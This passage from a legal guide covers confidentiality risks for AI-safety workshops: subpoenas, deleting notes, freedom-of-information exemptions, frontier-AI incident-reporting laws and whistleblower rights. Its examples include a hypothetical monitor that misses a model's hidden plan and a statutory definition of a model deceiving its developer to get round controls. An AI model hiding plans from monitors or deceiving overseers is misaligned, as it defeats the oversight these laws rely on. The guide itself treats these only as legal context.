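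The two cases might apply to the imaginary workshop on monitoring, where thirteen of twenty guests expected the software to miss a hidden plan. Suppose an AI agent damages a hospital's records, and the hospital sues one of the developers, reads the institute's published finding, and subpoenas the notes. The hospital's need is not frivolous. The institute would produce the written promise it sent to guests, show that it always intended to publish, and argue that the hospital can question the developer's monitoring staff instead. A court that followed *Cusumano* would probably protect the notes, although the hospital could answer that it cannot know which staff attended. If federal prosecutors wanted the same notes for a criminal case against the developer, the institute would probably lose.

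### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed organisations that had been talking to its former staff. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, had sued to stop the company from becoming a for-profit business. NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas in connection with his lawsuit.

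One of them was The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston. It had helped publish a 50-page report on OpenAI whose sources included confidential conversations with former employees (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*). It had also organised an open letter and held private information about the signatories. In August 2025 Johnston received two 15-page subpoenas, one for the organisation and one for him. They asked for every source of funding and all documents about OpenAI's governance and structure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI also demanded all the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Johnston later said that the company wanted to know every former employee the group had spoken to and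 what the group had said to them.

A sheriff's deputy delivered a similar demand to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode. It covered his communications with former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode helped draft.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was defending itself against Musk and wanted to find out whether he was behind its critics. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring, and the other groups also seemed to oppose it. Kwon said delivery by a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure. His suspicion about Musk explains the questions about Musk's money, which Johnston says he would have been happy to answer (he and Calvin both deny that Musk funds them). It explains less well the demand for records of conversations with former employees about a state law. Joshua Achiam,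 then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, agreed that Musk was out to harm the company, but posted that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

The court expressed some doubt about OpenAI's approach but did not decide the question that matters to interviewers, which is whether a nonprofit had to hand over its conversations with former employees. Field quotes a judge who said in August 2025 that the court was reconsidering its permission for discovery about Musk's attempt to buy OpenAI, after seeing how much material the company was seeking. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further discovery about the $97.4 billion offer and any role Meta had played in it. By October Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted, because his lawyers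 advised him that the requests were unreasonable. OpenAI won the trial against Musk in spring 2026, so a court may never rule on the nonprofit's obligation in that case.

If a judge had applied the *Cusumano* test, The Midas Project would have had good arguments. It gathered the conversations for a published report, and it was not a party to the lawsuit. It could also have argued that its sources faced a danger Netscape's staff did not, because the company demanding their names was their former employer. Some sources may have held shares in OpenAI or hoped to work in the industry again.

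Even good legal arguments cost money to make. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the nonprofits would run up large legal fees whether they complied or fought. Encode has three staff, and Calvin said free legal help saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. When Johnston tried to buy legal insurance after the episode, every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. An organiser of confidential interviews should therefore find a lawyer, and someone to pay the fees, before the first interview, because a small institute without either may surrender notes that a court would have protected.

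### Private journals and disappearing messages

Interviewees may also keep notes. If a lab employee writes about a confidential conversation in a notebook at home, a judge may treat the notebook as company evidence.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept a journal in which he thought through company decisions, and it became evidence in the Musk case. Newspapers and authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement learned of it from unsealed court filings. In January 2026 Susman Godfrey (2026), a law firm representing them, asked the court to make OpenAI produce the relevant parts in the copyright litigation as well. The firm's letter quotes an entry in which Brockman wonders what would "take me to $1B", which the plaintiffs wanted as proof of OpenAI's commercial motives. OpenAI had not searched the journal for the copyright case and refused to, arguing that it might be unable to collect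 it because press reports described it as Brockman's personal diary. The plaintiffs replied that OpenAI had not said it had asked him for it.

On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over portions of Brockman's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She issued a short order and promised a fuller explanation later. The order alone does not establish that a junior researcher's diary could be demanded too, since Brockman runs the company and was writing about its most important decisions. But Wang also required production of some direct messages that OpenAI and Microsoft employees had sent from their personal X accounts, according to SDNY Blog, which follows the federal court in Manhattan. OpenAI had argued that it did not control those messages, because California law bars employers from requesting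 access to employees' social media accounts.

Disappearing messages are not much safer. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo for the board's independent directors, accusing the chief executive, Sam Altman, of persistent lying. He sent it by a form of disappearing email, but it had become Exhibit 19 by the time he was questioned under oath in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of that questioning, he explains that he had worried the memo would leak.

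Sutskever had also written a memo about Brockman, and his lawyers still had a copy. When Musk's lawyer asked who else might have one, Sutskever's lawyer objected. Musk's lawyer replied that giving a document to a lawyer does not make it privileged. Later that month, a magistrate judge ordered Sutskever to produce the memo, and the district judge upheld the order, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025). An interviewer should not expect to protect notes by giving them to a lawyer for safekeeping.

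Courts can also order evidence from one case to be produced in another. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce testimony from the Musk case in the copyright litigation, including depositions of Altman and Brockman. Sutskever's lawyers had designated his deposition highly confidential from the start, but parts of it still became public. A participant worried about one lawsuit therefore has to consider later ones too, including those not yet filed.

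### What keeping no notes achieves

For most AI risk workshops, the most reliable protection is probably to keep no notes or recordings. A subpoena for documents covers only documents that exist, and the recipient does not have to write an account to satisfy it. This protection doesn't depend on which court hears the case. There are also no notes or recordings to steal or leak.

A litigant can subpoena the organiser or a guest to a deposition, where a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial. Neither the Chatham House Rule nor the absence of notes entitles the witness to refuse to answer. The protection in *Cusumano* may help the researcher, but it is much less likely to help an engineer who attended as a guest and has no plan to publish. Every guest is a potential witness, and calendar entries, travel bookings and invitation emails can show who attended.

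Witnesses forget, which limits what a deposition can recover. When Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever what a director had said to prompt the memo on Altman, Sutskever remembered only that the director had asked something like whether he had screenshots. He thought the director was most likely Adam D'Angelo, but could not recall when the request came. A guest questioned two years after a workshop would probably remember no more than that, but might still recall that a colleague had called a safeguard useless. A witness who falsely claims to have forgotten commits perjury, so an organiser must never suggest that guests do so.

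Avoiding a subpoena is unlikely to work for long. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that process servers and investigators tried 11 times to deliver a deposition subpoena in the Musk case to a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, until a judge allowed Musk's side to send it by courier.

Keeping no notes can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If Schell had accused Cusumano and Yoffie of inventing his quotation, the tape could have cleared them. Without a record, an institute can't prove that it summarised a meeting fairly, and a participant can't prove that a newspaper misquoted her.

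An organiser may delete existing notes on a routine schedule, for example two weeks after the summary appears, as long as nobody has a legal duty to keep them. For the parties to a lawsuit, that duty begins once they can reasonably expect the litigation. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge who finds that a party let electronic evidence disappear to deprive its opponent of it may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or even decide the case against it. For someone outside the lawsuit, the duty usually begins when a subpoena arrives, and a judge can hold them in contempt if they then delete the notes. Under criminal law, anyone who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not started yet.

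Deleting records can backfire, as it did in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. OpenAI had deleted data that came from LibGen, a library of pirated books. Judge Wang ordered the company to disclose its in-house lawyers' communications about the deletion because they could help show that any infringement was deliberate, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Similarly, an email about deleting workshop notes to keep them from opposing lawyers could do more damage than the notes.

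A court can also order someone to keep records they have promised to delete. In 2025 Wang required OpenAI to preserve all of ChatGPT's outputs from users' conversations, and the district judge refused to reconsider the order (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025). The district judge thought it reasonable to infer that some users would want to delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. An organiser who tells participants that the notes "will be gone in two weeks" should add that a legal demand may stop the deletion.

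Frontier developers are always facing lawsuits, so it is hard to say when an AI institute should expect litigation. Knowing about those lawsuits probably does not oblige an uninvolved institute to keep all its notes. But if a guest describes an accident that has injured someone, or a developer's lawyers write to ask about the workshop, the organiser should stop deleting notes and recordings and call a lawyer. The safest course is to set the deletion schedule before the meeting and follow it every time, so that nobody can suspect the organiser of choosing awkward notes to delete. Officials who attend may have separate duties to keep records, and their notes may be open to freedom-of-information requests.

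### Certificates of Confidentiality

American health law offers some researchers much stronger protection. A Certificate of Confidentiality, issued under the Public Health Service Act, forbids researchers from disclosing identifiable, sensitive information about a participant in any federal, state or local legal proceeding unless the participant consents. It applies in both criminal and civil cases, and the researcher does not have to win a balancing test. Congress created the certificates in 1970 for studies of drug use, whose participants were often admitting to crimes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) now issues them automatically for research it funds that collects such information. Researchers with other funding can apply, but the NIH may refuse.

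Some AI risk interviews might qualify. The statute covers a broad range of work, "biomedical, behavioral, clinical, or other research", but NIH expects the study to have ethics board approval and a subject within the health mission of its parent department. A university project that interviewed lab staff about whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, or about chatbots and suicide, would have a plausible case. Interviews about the probability that AI escapes human control would have a weaker one. An applicant could argue that human extinction is a public health problem, but that argument is too uncertain to plan a project around. A policy workshop not designed as research would probably not qualify, whatever its subject.

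A further difficulty is that a certificate protects information about an individual. An engineer's name, job and fears for her career clearly fit that definition. But her statement that a filter fails in Welsh is about a model, so a litigant could argue that the researcher should hand it over with her name removed. If she works in a team of four, the statement might still identify her. The statute partly guards against this, because it also covers information that carries even a very small risk of identifying the person.

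A certificate restrains the people who hold the research data, but it does not stop a lawyer from questioning the engineer herself or bind a court in another country. Most organisers will have to manage without one, and their main decision is what kind of record to create. The ratings below assume a US civil lawsuit and an organiser who is not a party to it.

| Type of record | Exposure | Evidential value |
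|---|---|---|
| Recording | Very high: the voice identifies the speaker, and transcription or backup services may hold further copies | Very high: it preserves the exact words and the question that prompted them |
| Attributed notes | High: they give a litigant a list of people to question | Good if someone wrote them the same day, though they show what the note-taker understood rather than the exact words |
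| Unattributed notes | Moderate: a court can still order their production, job details may identify speakers, and a lawyer can ask the note-taker who said what | Fair: they support a summary of the discussion but cannot show how many people held a view |
| Memory alone | Low for document demands, but a lawyer can question everyone who attended | Poor: it fades, and witnesses may contradict one another with nothing to settle the matter |

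## Preparing for public-records requests when officials take part

Anyone can ask a public body for its records without giving a reason, whereas a subpoena requires a lawsuit or an investigation. If an official takes notes at a closed workshop, they normally become records of her department, which has to answer requests for them. The organiser's promise of confidentiality doesn't change this, because a department can't sign away its duties under access law. Its agreement to the promise would only help it argue for an exemption. An email from one official can make the discussion public even if no other guest writes anything down.

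Organisers tend to overlook that public-records laws can apply to people outside the civil service. In Britain the law also covers universities and public research funders, and in the United States most state universities fall under state records laws. Some of the four academics at the imaginary workshop on monitoring may therefore hold records that a journalist can request.

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to recorded information, so nobody can use it to make an official write down what she remembers. But it covers messages about official business on a private phone, as well as what the organiser sends to officials. For example, an invitation with the full guest list attached becomes a public body's record when it arrives in an official's inbox.

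### The UK exemptions

A British public body normally has 20 working days to reply, but it can take longer if it needs to weigh the public interest. A requester who is refused can complain to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal and, on points of law, to the Upper Tribunal. Only Upper Tribunal decisions set precedents. Most exemptions are "qualified", so the body must still release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

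| Exemption | What it protects | Public-interest test | Weak point for a closed workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 41, confidence | Information from someone outside the body, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a person could sue over | No, but an exceptional public interest can defeat the claim of breach | It leaves out the official's own opinions |
| Section 36, free and frank exchange | Advice and discussion that disclosure would be likely to inhibit, in the reasonable opinion of a "qualified person" (in a department, a minister) | Yes | General claims about candour often fail |
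| Section 35, policy formulation | Information held by a government department that relates to making policy | Yes | Universities cannot use it, and it weakens once the policy is settled |
| Section 43, commercial interests | Trade secrets, and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's business | Yes | A forecast of catastrophe is rarely commercial |

Section 40, which covers personal data, usually protects the names of private individuals, without a separate public-interest test. Because AI safety overlaps with security work, a department may also be able to use the exemptions for national security and for information from the intelligence agencies.

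### Information given in confidence

Section 41 is the exemption that most closely matches an organiser's promise of confidentiality, and it relies on the *Coco v Clark* test for breach of confidence. In *UKRI v (1) ICO and (2) Kirkham* (2026), the Upper Tribunal explained whose expectations count. Reuben Kirkham had asked UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public funder, for reports that doctoral training centres had submitted to a mid-term review. The First-tier Tribunal found that the reports were not confidential, partly because UKRI had published some case studies as publicity.

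Judge Church found several errors in the tribunal's reasoning. The tribunal should have asked what the people who supplied the information reasonably expected, and on what terms they supplied it, rather than how UKRI regarded it. Publishing two case studies did not make the rest of the information public. The tribunal had also weighed the public interest as if section 41 were a qualified exemption, when only an "exceptional" case justifies breaking a confidence. He sent the case back for a fresh decision, so his ruling doesn't settle whether the centres' reports will stay private.

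A written promise sent before the meeting is good evidence of what guests expected. An exception for legal demands, like the one in the sample promise, should not undermine it. The funding contract in Kirkham's case also mentioned possible disclosure under access law, but this did not matter because section 41 depends on whether a release *outside* the Act would breach confidence.

The Chatham House Rule is a weaker basis for a section 41 claim, because it allows guests to use what they hear. If a department releases a remark without the speaker's name or employer, it's hard to see what confidence it has broken. The Upper Tribunal's decision in *Sokal v IC and University of Essex* (2026) supports this view. Alan Sokal had asked the university for a fuller version of a barrister's report on how it had treated two invited speakers. Judge Jacobs said the interest section 41 protected in that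 case was in preventing anyone from identifying an individual as the source of particular information. He accepted the lower tribunal's test of whether a "motivated intruder" could work out from the remaining clues who had contributed.

An organiser who wants to keep the substance of a discussion confidential, as well as the speakers' identities, should expressly promise to do both. An engineer's remark about an unreleased model may reveal her employer's secrets, so the developer may also have a claim for breach of confidence. Section 41 of the UK Freedom of Information Act covers a breach that any person could sue over, including the developer.

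We know of no British decision on how the Chatham House Rule affects an information request, though one may exist among the notices of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In *HM Treasury (Decision Notice)* (2013), the ICO let the Treasury withhold information about the Chancellor's attendance at the 2011 Bilderberg meeting, a well-known closed conference. It relied on the exemptions for international relations and the economy, neither of which depends on a promise of confidentiality to guests.

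### When a claim about candour fails

Departments often argue that disclosure would have a "chilling effect", making people speak less frankly in future. The First-tier Tribunal rejected this argument in *Edward Williams v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), usually called *Williams v FCDO*. Williams wanted the briefing officials had prepared for David Cameron's visit to China in December 2013. The tribunal let the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) withhold passages that could damage relations with China. For most of the rest, the department relied on section 36 and a minister's opinion that disclosure would inhibit frank advice.

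The minister had given one opinion on the whole briefing, and neither she nor the department's witness pointed to anything in the remaining passages that would make officials more cautious. The tribunal noted that officials who write such briefings already know their work may become public, and it saw "no more than a very remote risk" of a chilling effect. It found the minister's opinion unreasonable and ordered the Foreign Office to release the passages.

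Williams's case sets no precedent, and it concerned civil servants, from whom tribunals expect courage and independence. An engineer who could lose her job has a better reason to hold back. However, the tribunal quoted an earlier Upper Tribunal decision that outside organisations sitting on public boards must be assumed to know about the access laws when they take part. An organiser could fairly say that this reasoning does not apply to a guest at a private workshop, who has not joined a public board. But a guest who has been told that an official's notes may have to be disclosed will find it harder to claim surprise.

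Other section 36 claims have succeeded when the material was recent and the harm was specific. The Home Office minister Chris Philp met Facewatch, a company that sells facial recognition to shops, in March 2023, and a requester asked for the papers that August. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) let the department withhold the whole briefing. The Home Office had argued that officials could not assess a company candidly if the company might soon read the assessment, and that policy on facial recognition was still developing.

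In Sokal's case, the university successfully used section 36 to protect people who had contributed to an investigation. The tribunal gave weight to future participants' need to trust that such a process would be confidential "as explained to them or expected by them". This reasoning helps organisers of expert interviews more than anything in Williams's case hurts them, because it concerns people who speak voluntarily. But the tribunal also counted it in the university's favour that most of the report had already been published, so a body that refuses to release anything will have a weaker case.

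Even if the opinion under section 36 is reasonable, the department must still satisfy the public-interest test. In the Upper Tribunal's *Cabinet Office v ICO* (2025), about Priti Patel's job with a communications company, the Cabinet Office had applied section 36 correctly but still had to disclose the information, with all but three names removed. In Kirkham's case, the funder's chief executive gave an opinion so brief that the tribunal could give it very little weight. Solicitors Journal's *English Heritage Trust v Information Commissioner* reports that English Heritage argued disclosure would make the historians who advise its blue plaques panel less candid. The First-tier Tribunal accepted the concern in principle but was not persuaded on the facts, and it dismissed the charity's appeal in *The English Heritage Trust v The Information Commissioner* (2026).

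Sokal also argued that the university should not use section 36 to fill gaps left by sections 40 and 41, since a specific rule ought to override a general one. Judge Jacobs disagreed because Parliament had given some exemptions priority over others but had not done so for these three, so all of them can apply to the same passage. By contrast, a department can use section 36 only for information that section 35 does not cover.

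### Policy and commercial interests

Departments often find section 35 easier to use than section 36, because the information only has to relate to making policy and no minister has to predict harm from disclosure. In *HM Treasury* (2026), the ICO let the Treasury withhold notes and minutes of a 2024 meeting with the Finance and Leasing Association, a trade body. The Home Office withheld parts of the minutes of the Facewatch meeting under section 35 and released the rest. Because AI policy changes so often, a department could still make this argument about an AI workshop long afterwards, provided it can name the policy.

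Section 43 is suited to withholding details about products and negotiations. In the ICO's *Cabinet Office* (2025), the government first withheld the whole note of a meeting between an adviser to Rishi Sunak and the Indian company Reliance Industries, then released it with redactions. The ICO upheld the remaining redactions under sections 43 and 40.

These exemptions may not be available if the workshop discusses data centres' electricity use or emissions. Environmental information falls under the separate Environmental Information Regulations, which apply a public-interest test even to confidential business information. Local Government Lawyer's *Tribunal orders disclosure of information on meetings between minister and private companies* reports that the journalist Lucas Amin sought minutes and briefings from a Welsh Secretary's meetings with Toyota, Shell and others about net zero. The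 department's reference number suggests that it handled the request under these regulations. The First-tier Tribunal, in *Lucas Amin v The Information Commissioner*, ordered the department to release the material with only junior civil servants' details removed.

### Federal records in the United States

The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies and has no general public-interest test. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person or company. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. An unreleased model's failure on a test would probably count as commercial information, but an engineer's estimate of the chance of human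 extinction probably would not.

Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation that comes before a decision. An official's memo recommending a policy can qualify, but the agency must usually release facts that it can separate from the advice. An email from a guest to the official is harder to protect. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from tribes pursuing their own interests as internal to the government. The names of private guests would fall under Exemption 6, which requires weighing personal privacy against the public interest.

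Since 2016 agencies have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from disclosure. A federal appeals court applied this requirement strictly in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021) and rejected generic statements that disclosure would chill debate. An American agency that relied on the kind of opinion the Foreign Office gave in Williams's case would probably lose too.

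Federal officials cannot avoid disclosure by deleting everything, because the Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep records of their activities and decisions and to destroy them only under approved schedules. An official who uses a personal account for government business must copy the message to an official account when she sends it or forward it to one within 20 days. Rough notes kept for her own use may not count as agency records, but a summary she sends to colleagues almost certainly does. Organisers should not ask officials to use disappearing messages.

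### When an expert group must meet in public

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to groups that an agency or the President establishes or "utilizes" to obtain advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. The agency has to file a charter for the group, balance its membership, announce its meetings and normally let the public attend. It can close a meeting for specific reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or classified information, but must explain why in writing and still keep minutes.

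The Supreme Court read "utilizes" in the Federal Advisory Committee Act narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). The Justice Department regularly consulted an American Bar Association committee about possible judicial nominees, but the Court held that the Act did not apply because the association had created the committee and the government did not control it. Federal regulations also exclude groups that meet to exchange information or to give advice as individuals rather than as a group.

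A think tank that invites two officials to its own workshop is therefore unlikely to need an open meeting. The requirement is more likely to apply if an agency chooses the guests, sets the agenda and asks for a joint recommendation. Asking each expert for a separate estimate is safer than asking the group to agree on one. Before sending invitations, the organiser should settle with the agency's lawyers whether the Act applies, because a group that falls under it cannot promise a closed discussion by adopting the Chatham House Rule.

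Congress can hold closed forums, as the Senate did on AI in 2023, because the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it and the advisory-committee law covers only advice to the President and agencies. But if an agency official attends one and writes a memo for her office, a journalist can request the memo from the agency.

### A summary sent to colleagues

Suppose one of the officials at the monitoring workshop works for the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. That evening she emails six colleagues a list of the guests. She writes that an engineer at a named developer said its monitor had missed a hidden plan in tests of an unreleased model, and that thirteen of the twenty guests expected such failures. She recommends that ministers require outside testing. A journalist reads in the organiser's public summary that government officials took part, and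 asks the department for every record of the workshop.

The department has to search for the email, any replies and the organiser's invitation. Deleting the email now to keep it from the journalist would be a criminal offence. The department would probably remove the engineer's name under section 40. It would have a good case for withholding her account of the test under section 41, supported by the written promise and her employer's interest in secrecy, and could also cite section 43. The journalist might answer that the public has an exceptional interest in learning that a safeguard does not work. This would be a serious argument if the model were about to go on sale.

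The figure of thirteen is already public, so the department has no reason to withhold it. Section 35 should protect the recommendation while ministers are considering it, but less so after they decide. If the email also contains a page of general discussion, the department would need to explain why releasing *that page* would make people less frank, and it may not be able to.

The journalist would most likely receive a redacted email and could then appeal, which might take years. The Foreign Office first answered Williams in August 2023, and the tribunal ordered the release in March 2026. The request about Patel dates from August 2019, and the Upper Tribunal decided it in March 2025. Delay protects participants in practice, but an organiser can't promise a delay.

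At an American agency, Exemption 5 would probably cover the recommendation, Exemption 4 the test result and Exemption 6 the engineer's name. The agency would normally notify a company before releasing its confidential commercial information, so that the company can object. British guidance also encourages departments to consult outsiders whose interests are at stake. In this example, contacting the company could harm the engineer more than the newspaper story, because her employer would learn that someone had described the failed test at a workshop. Only three of its staff were in the room, so it would soon identify her.

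The official could have avoided most of this by writing that the workshop had raised doubts about monitoring and that she recommended outside tests, without naming a developer or describing a speaker. Before the meeting, organisers should find out which guests work for public bodies and what they need to write down, and ask them to write their notes this way. Organisers should also avoid sending the guest list to official email accounts, and tell the other participants that some guests' notes may be open to public-records requests.

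## Handling duties to report what is heard

A reporting duty can oblige a guest to pass on what she heard, in some cases within a day, even if no one has sent a subpoena or records request. An organiser cannot cancel such a duty by promising confidentiality, and guests at the same meeting may have different duties.

### Who owes what to whom

An engineer at the imaginary workshop on monitoring might describe a safety failure at her own company. Her contract and the company's security policy probably require her to report failures internally and keep them from outsiders, and the institute's promise does not release her from either duty. The incident-reporting laws described below apply to the company and do not require her personally to contact an authority. If the company is listed in Britain or the EU, market-abuse law also forbids her to share price-sensitive information outside the normal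 course of her job.

A colleague from the same company may be in a more awkward position than the engineer. Company policy may require him to report that someone described the failure to outsiders, and to report the failure itself if the security team doesn't know about it. After OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026, he might worry about his own job if he keeps quiet. A listener from a competitor usually has no duty to the engineer's company, but her own employer may expect to hear about a flaw that could affect its systems. The sample promise allows her to pass on a general warning. If she passes on technical details of an unreleased model, the engineer's company could accuse her employer of acquiring its trade secrets.

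Securities law mostly restricts what listeners do with the information. Under a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, someone who agrees to keep information confidential and then trades on it can be liable for insider trading. Accepting the workshop's promise of confidentiality could therefore make a guest liable if he hears about a serious incident at Google DeepMind and sells shares in its listed parent, Alphabet. Under a rule that the SEC adopted in 2023, listed companies must themselves disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and they may not delay that decision unreasonably. The same rules will apply to any other developer once it lists.

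Officials' duties depend on the country and the post. Under the UK's Civil Service Code, officials should report evidence of criminal or unlawful activity to the police or another appropriate authority. US federal employees must disclose waste, fraud, abuse and corruption, a duty that mostly concerns the government itself, but intelligence agencies also have to report some possible crimes by outsiders to the Justice Department. Almost every official has to keep a manager informed, who may have sent her to the workshop to learn which safeguards fail.

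A think tank that organises a workshop generally has no legal duty to report a danger it hears about. University researchers also answer to an ethics board, which may require an exception to confidentiality for imminent harm, meaning a serious near-term threat to someone's life or safety. US federal rules require researchers to tell participants how far the confidentiality of their records extends. If the consent form says that the interviewer *will* report such a threat, she must, but if it says she *may*, she has to use her judgement. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must protect identifiable people whom a patient threatens, but that duty depends on the relationship between therapist and patient, which an ordinary interviewer doesn't have with a participant.

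Some criminal laws apply to everyone present. In Britain, anyone with information they believe might help prevent an act of terrorism must tell the police unless they have a reasonable excuse. An engineer's story about a user who asked a model for help with a nerve agent could qualify, and a court would be unlikely to accept the Chatham House Rule as an excuse. American federal law has no equivalent general duty. It does punish people who conceal a felony, but only if they do something to hide it beyond staying silent.

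### What frontier developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from 1 January 2027.

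The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds specific deadlines.

| Jurisdiction | Deadline | What starts the clock | Protection from public-records requests |
|---|---|---|---|
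| California | 15 days; 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | Reports are exempt from the state's records law |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer decides that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Reports are exempt from the state's records law |
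| EU | No fixed period in the Act. Under the code: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Under the code, the developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but the Commission may still have to weigh a request |

In all three jurisdictions the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, so a think tank guest hearing about one doesn't trigger it. SB 53 doesn't specify when an engineer's knowledge counts as the company's. American courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, if it relates to their duties. If an engineer who handles incidents describes one at the workshop, the deadline was therefore probably already running before she arrived.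 If she had told no one at work and a colleague from the incident team hears her story over lunch, the deadline may instead run from that conversation.

New York's wording leaves companies less room to delay than California's. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, explains that the 72 hours can begin once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it has not formally decided what happened. In California, a company might argue that it had discovered odd network traffic but not yet a critical safety incident.

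#### Which incidents count

The deadlines matter only if the incident is reportable, and many alarming ones are not. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois, which has a similar law, define a critical safety incident identically. The definition covers four situations:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
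2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A near miss therefore has to be reported only if it involves deception and meets the rest of the fourth definition. The EU's definition includes serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, as well as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code's five-day deadline also covers cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

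Reports to the American states can be very short. California's form requires the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum EU fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

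#### How far the shield extends

California's public-records law does not apply to incident reports, summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, or reports from protected whistleblowers. The legislature argued that publishing this information could endanger the public or interfere with the response to an incident. The emergency office can still forward a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. It will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028.

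The exemption protects only what the company tells the state, so it does not cover the organiser's notes or a British official's email about the same incident.

#### Proposed changes

California may soon shorten its 15-day reporting deadline. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*, 2026). In November his expert panel proposed cutting the deadline to 48 hours (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). None of this is law yet, because the legislature does not return until 7 December.

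There is no general federal duty to report. A draft House bill would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, but would block state laws on AI model development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A Senate bill would create a voluntary reporting system. Organisers should check the rules again shortly before each meeting.

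### The right to report

Guests may also have a *right* to report, which they can use or not. A confidentiality promise cannot validly take this right away, partly because companies could then opt out of regulation by having staff sign contracts that stop them from telling regulators about a danger. Contracts can still protect a company's secrets from competitors. English courts have refused since the nineteenth century to protect confidences that conceal serious wrongdoing, and American courts can refuse to enforce contracts that harm the public interest.

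Several statutes also protect people who make certain disclosures. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing any contract or policy that stops protected employees from reporting certain dangers. Britain's Employment Rights Act voids any agreement between a worker and an employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law.

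Under the SEC's rule, *no person* may impede someone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An organising institute could break this rule itself if its confidentiality promise forbade guests to talk to any authority.

#### Who has protection in the United States

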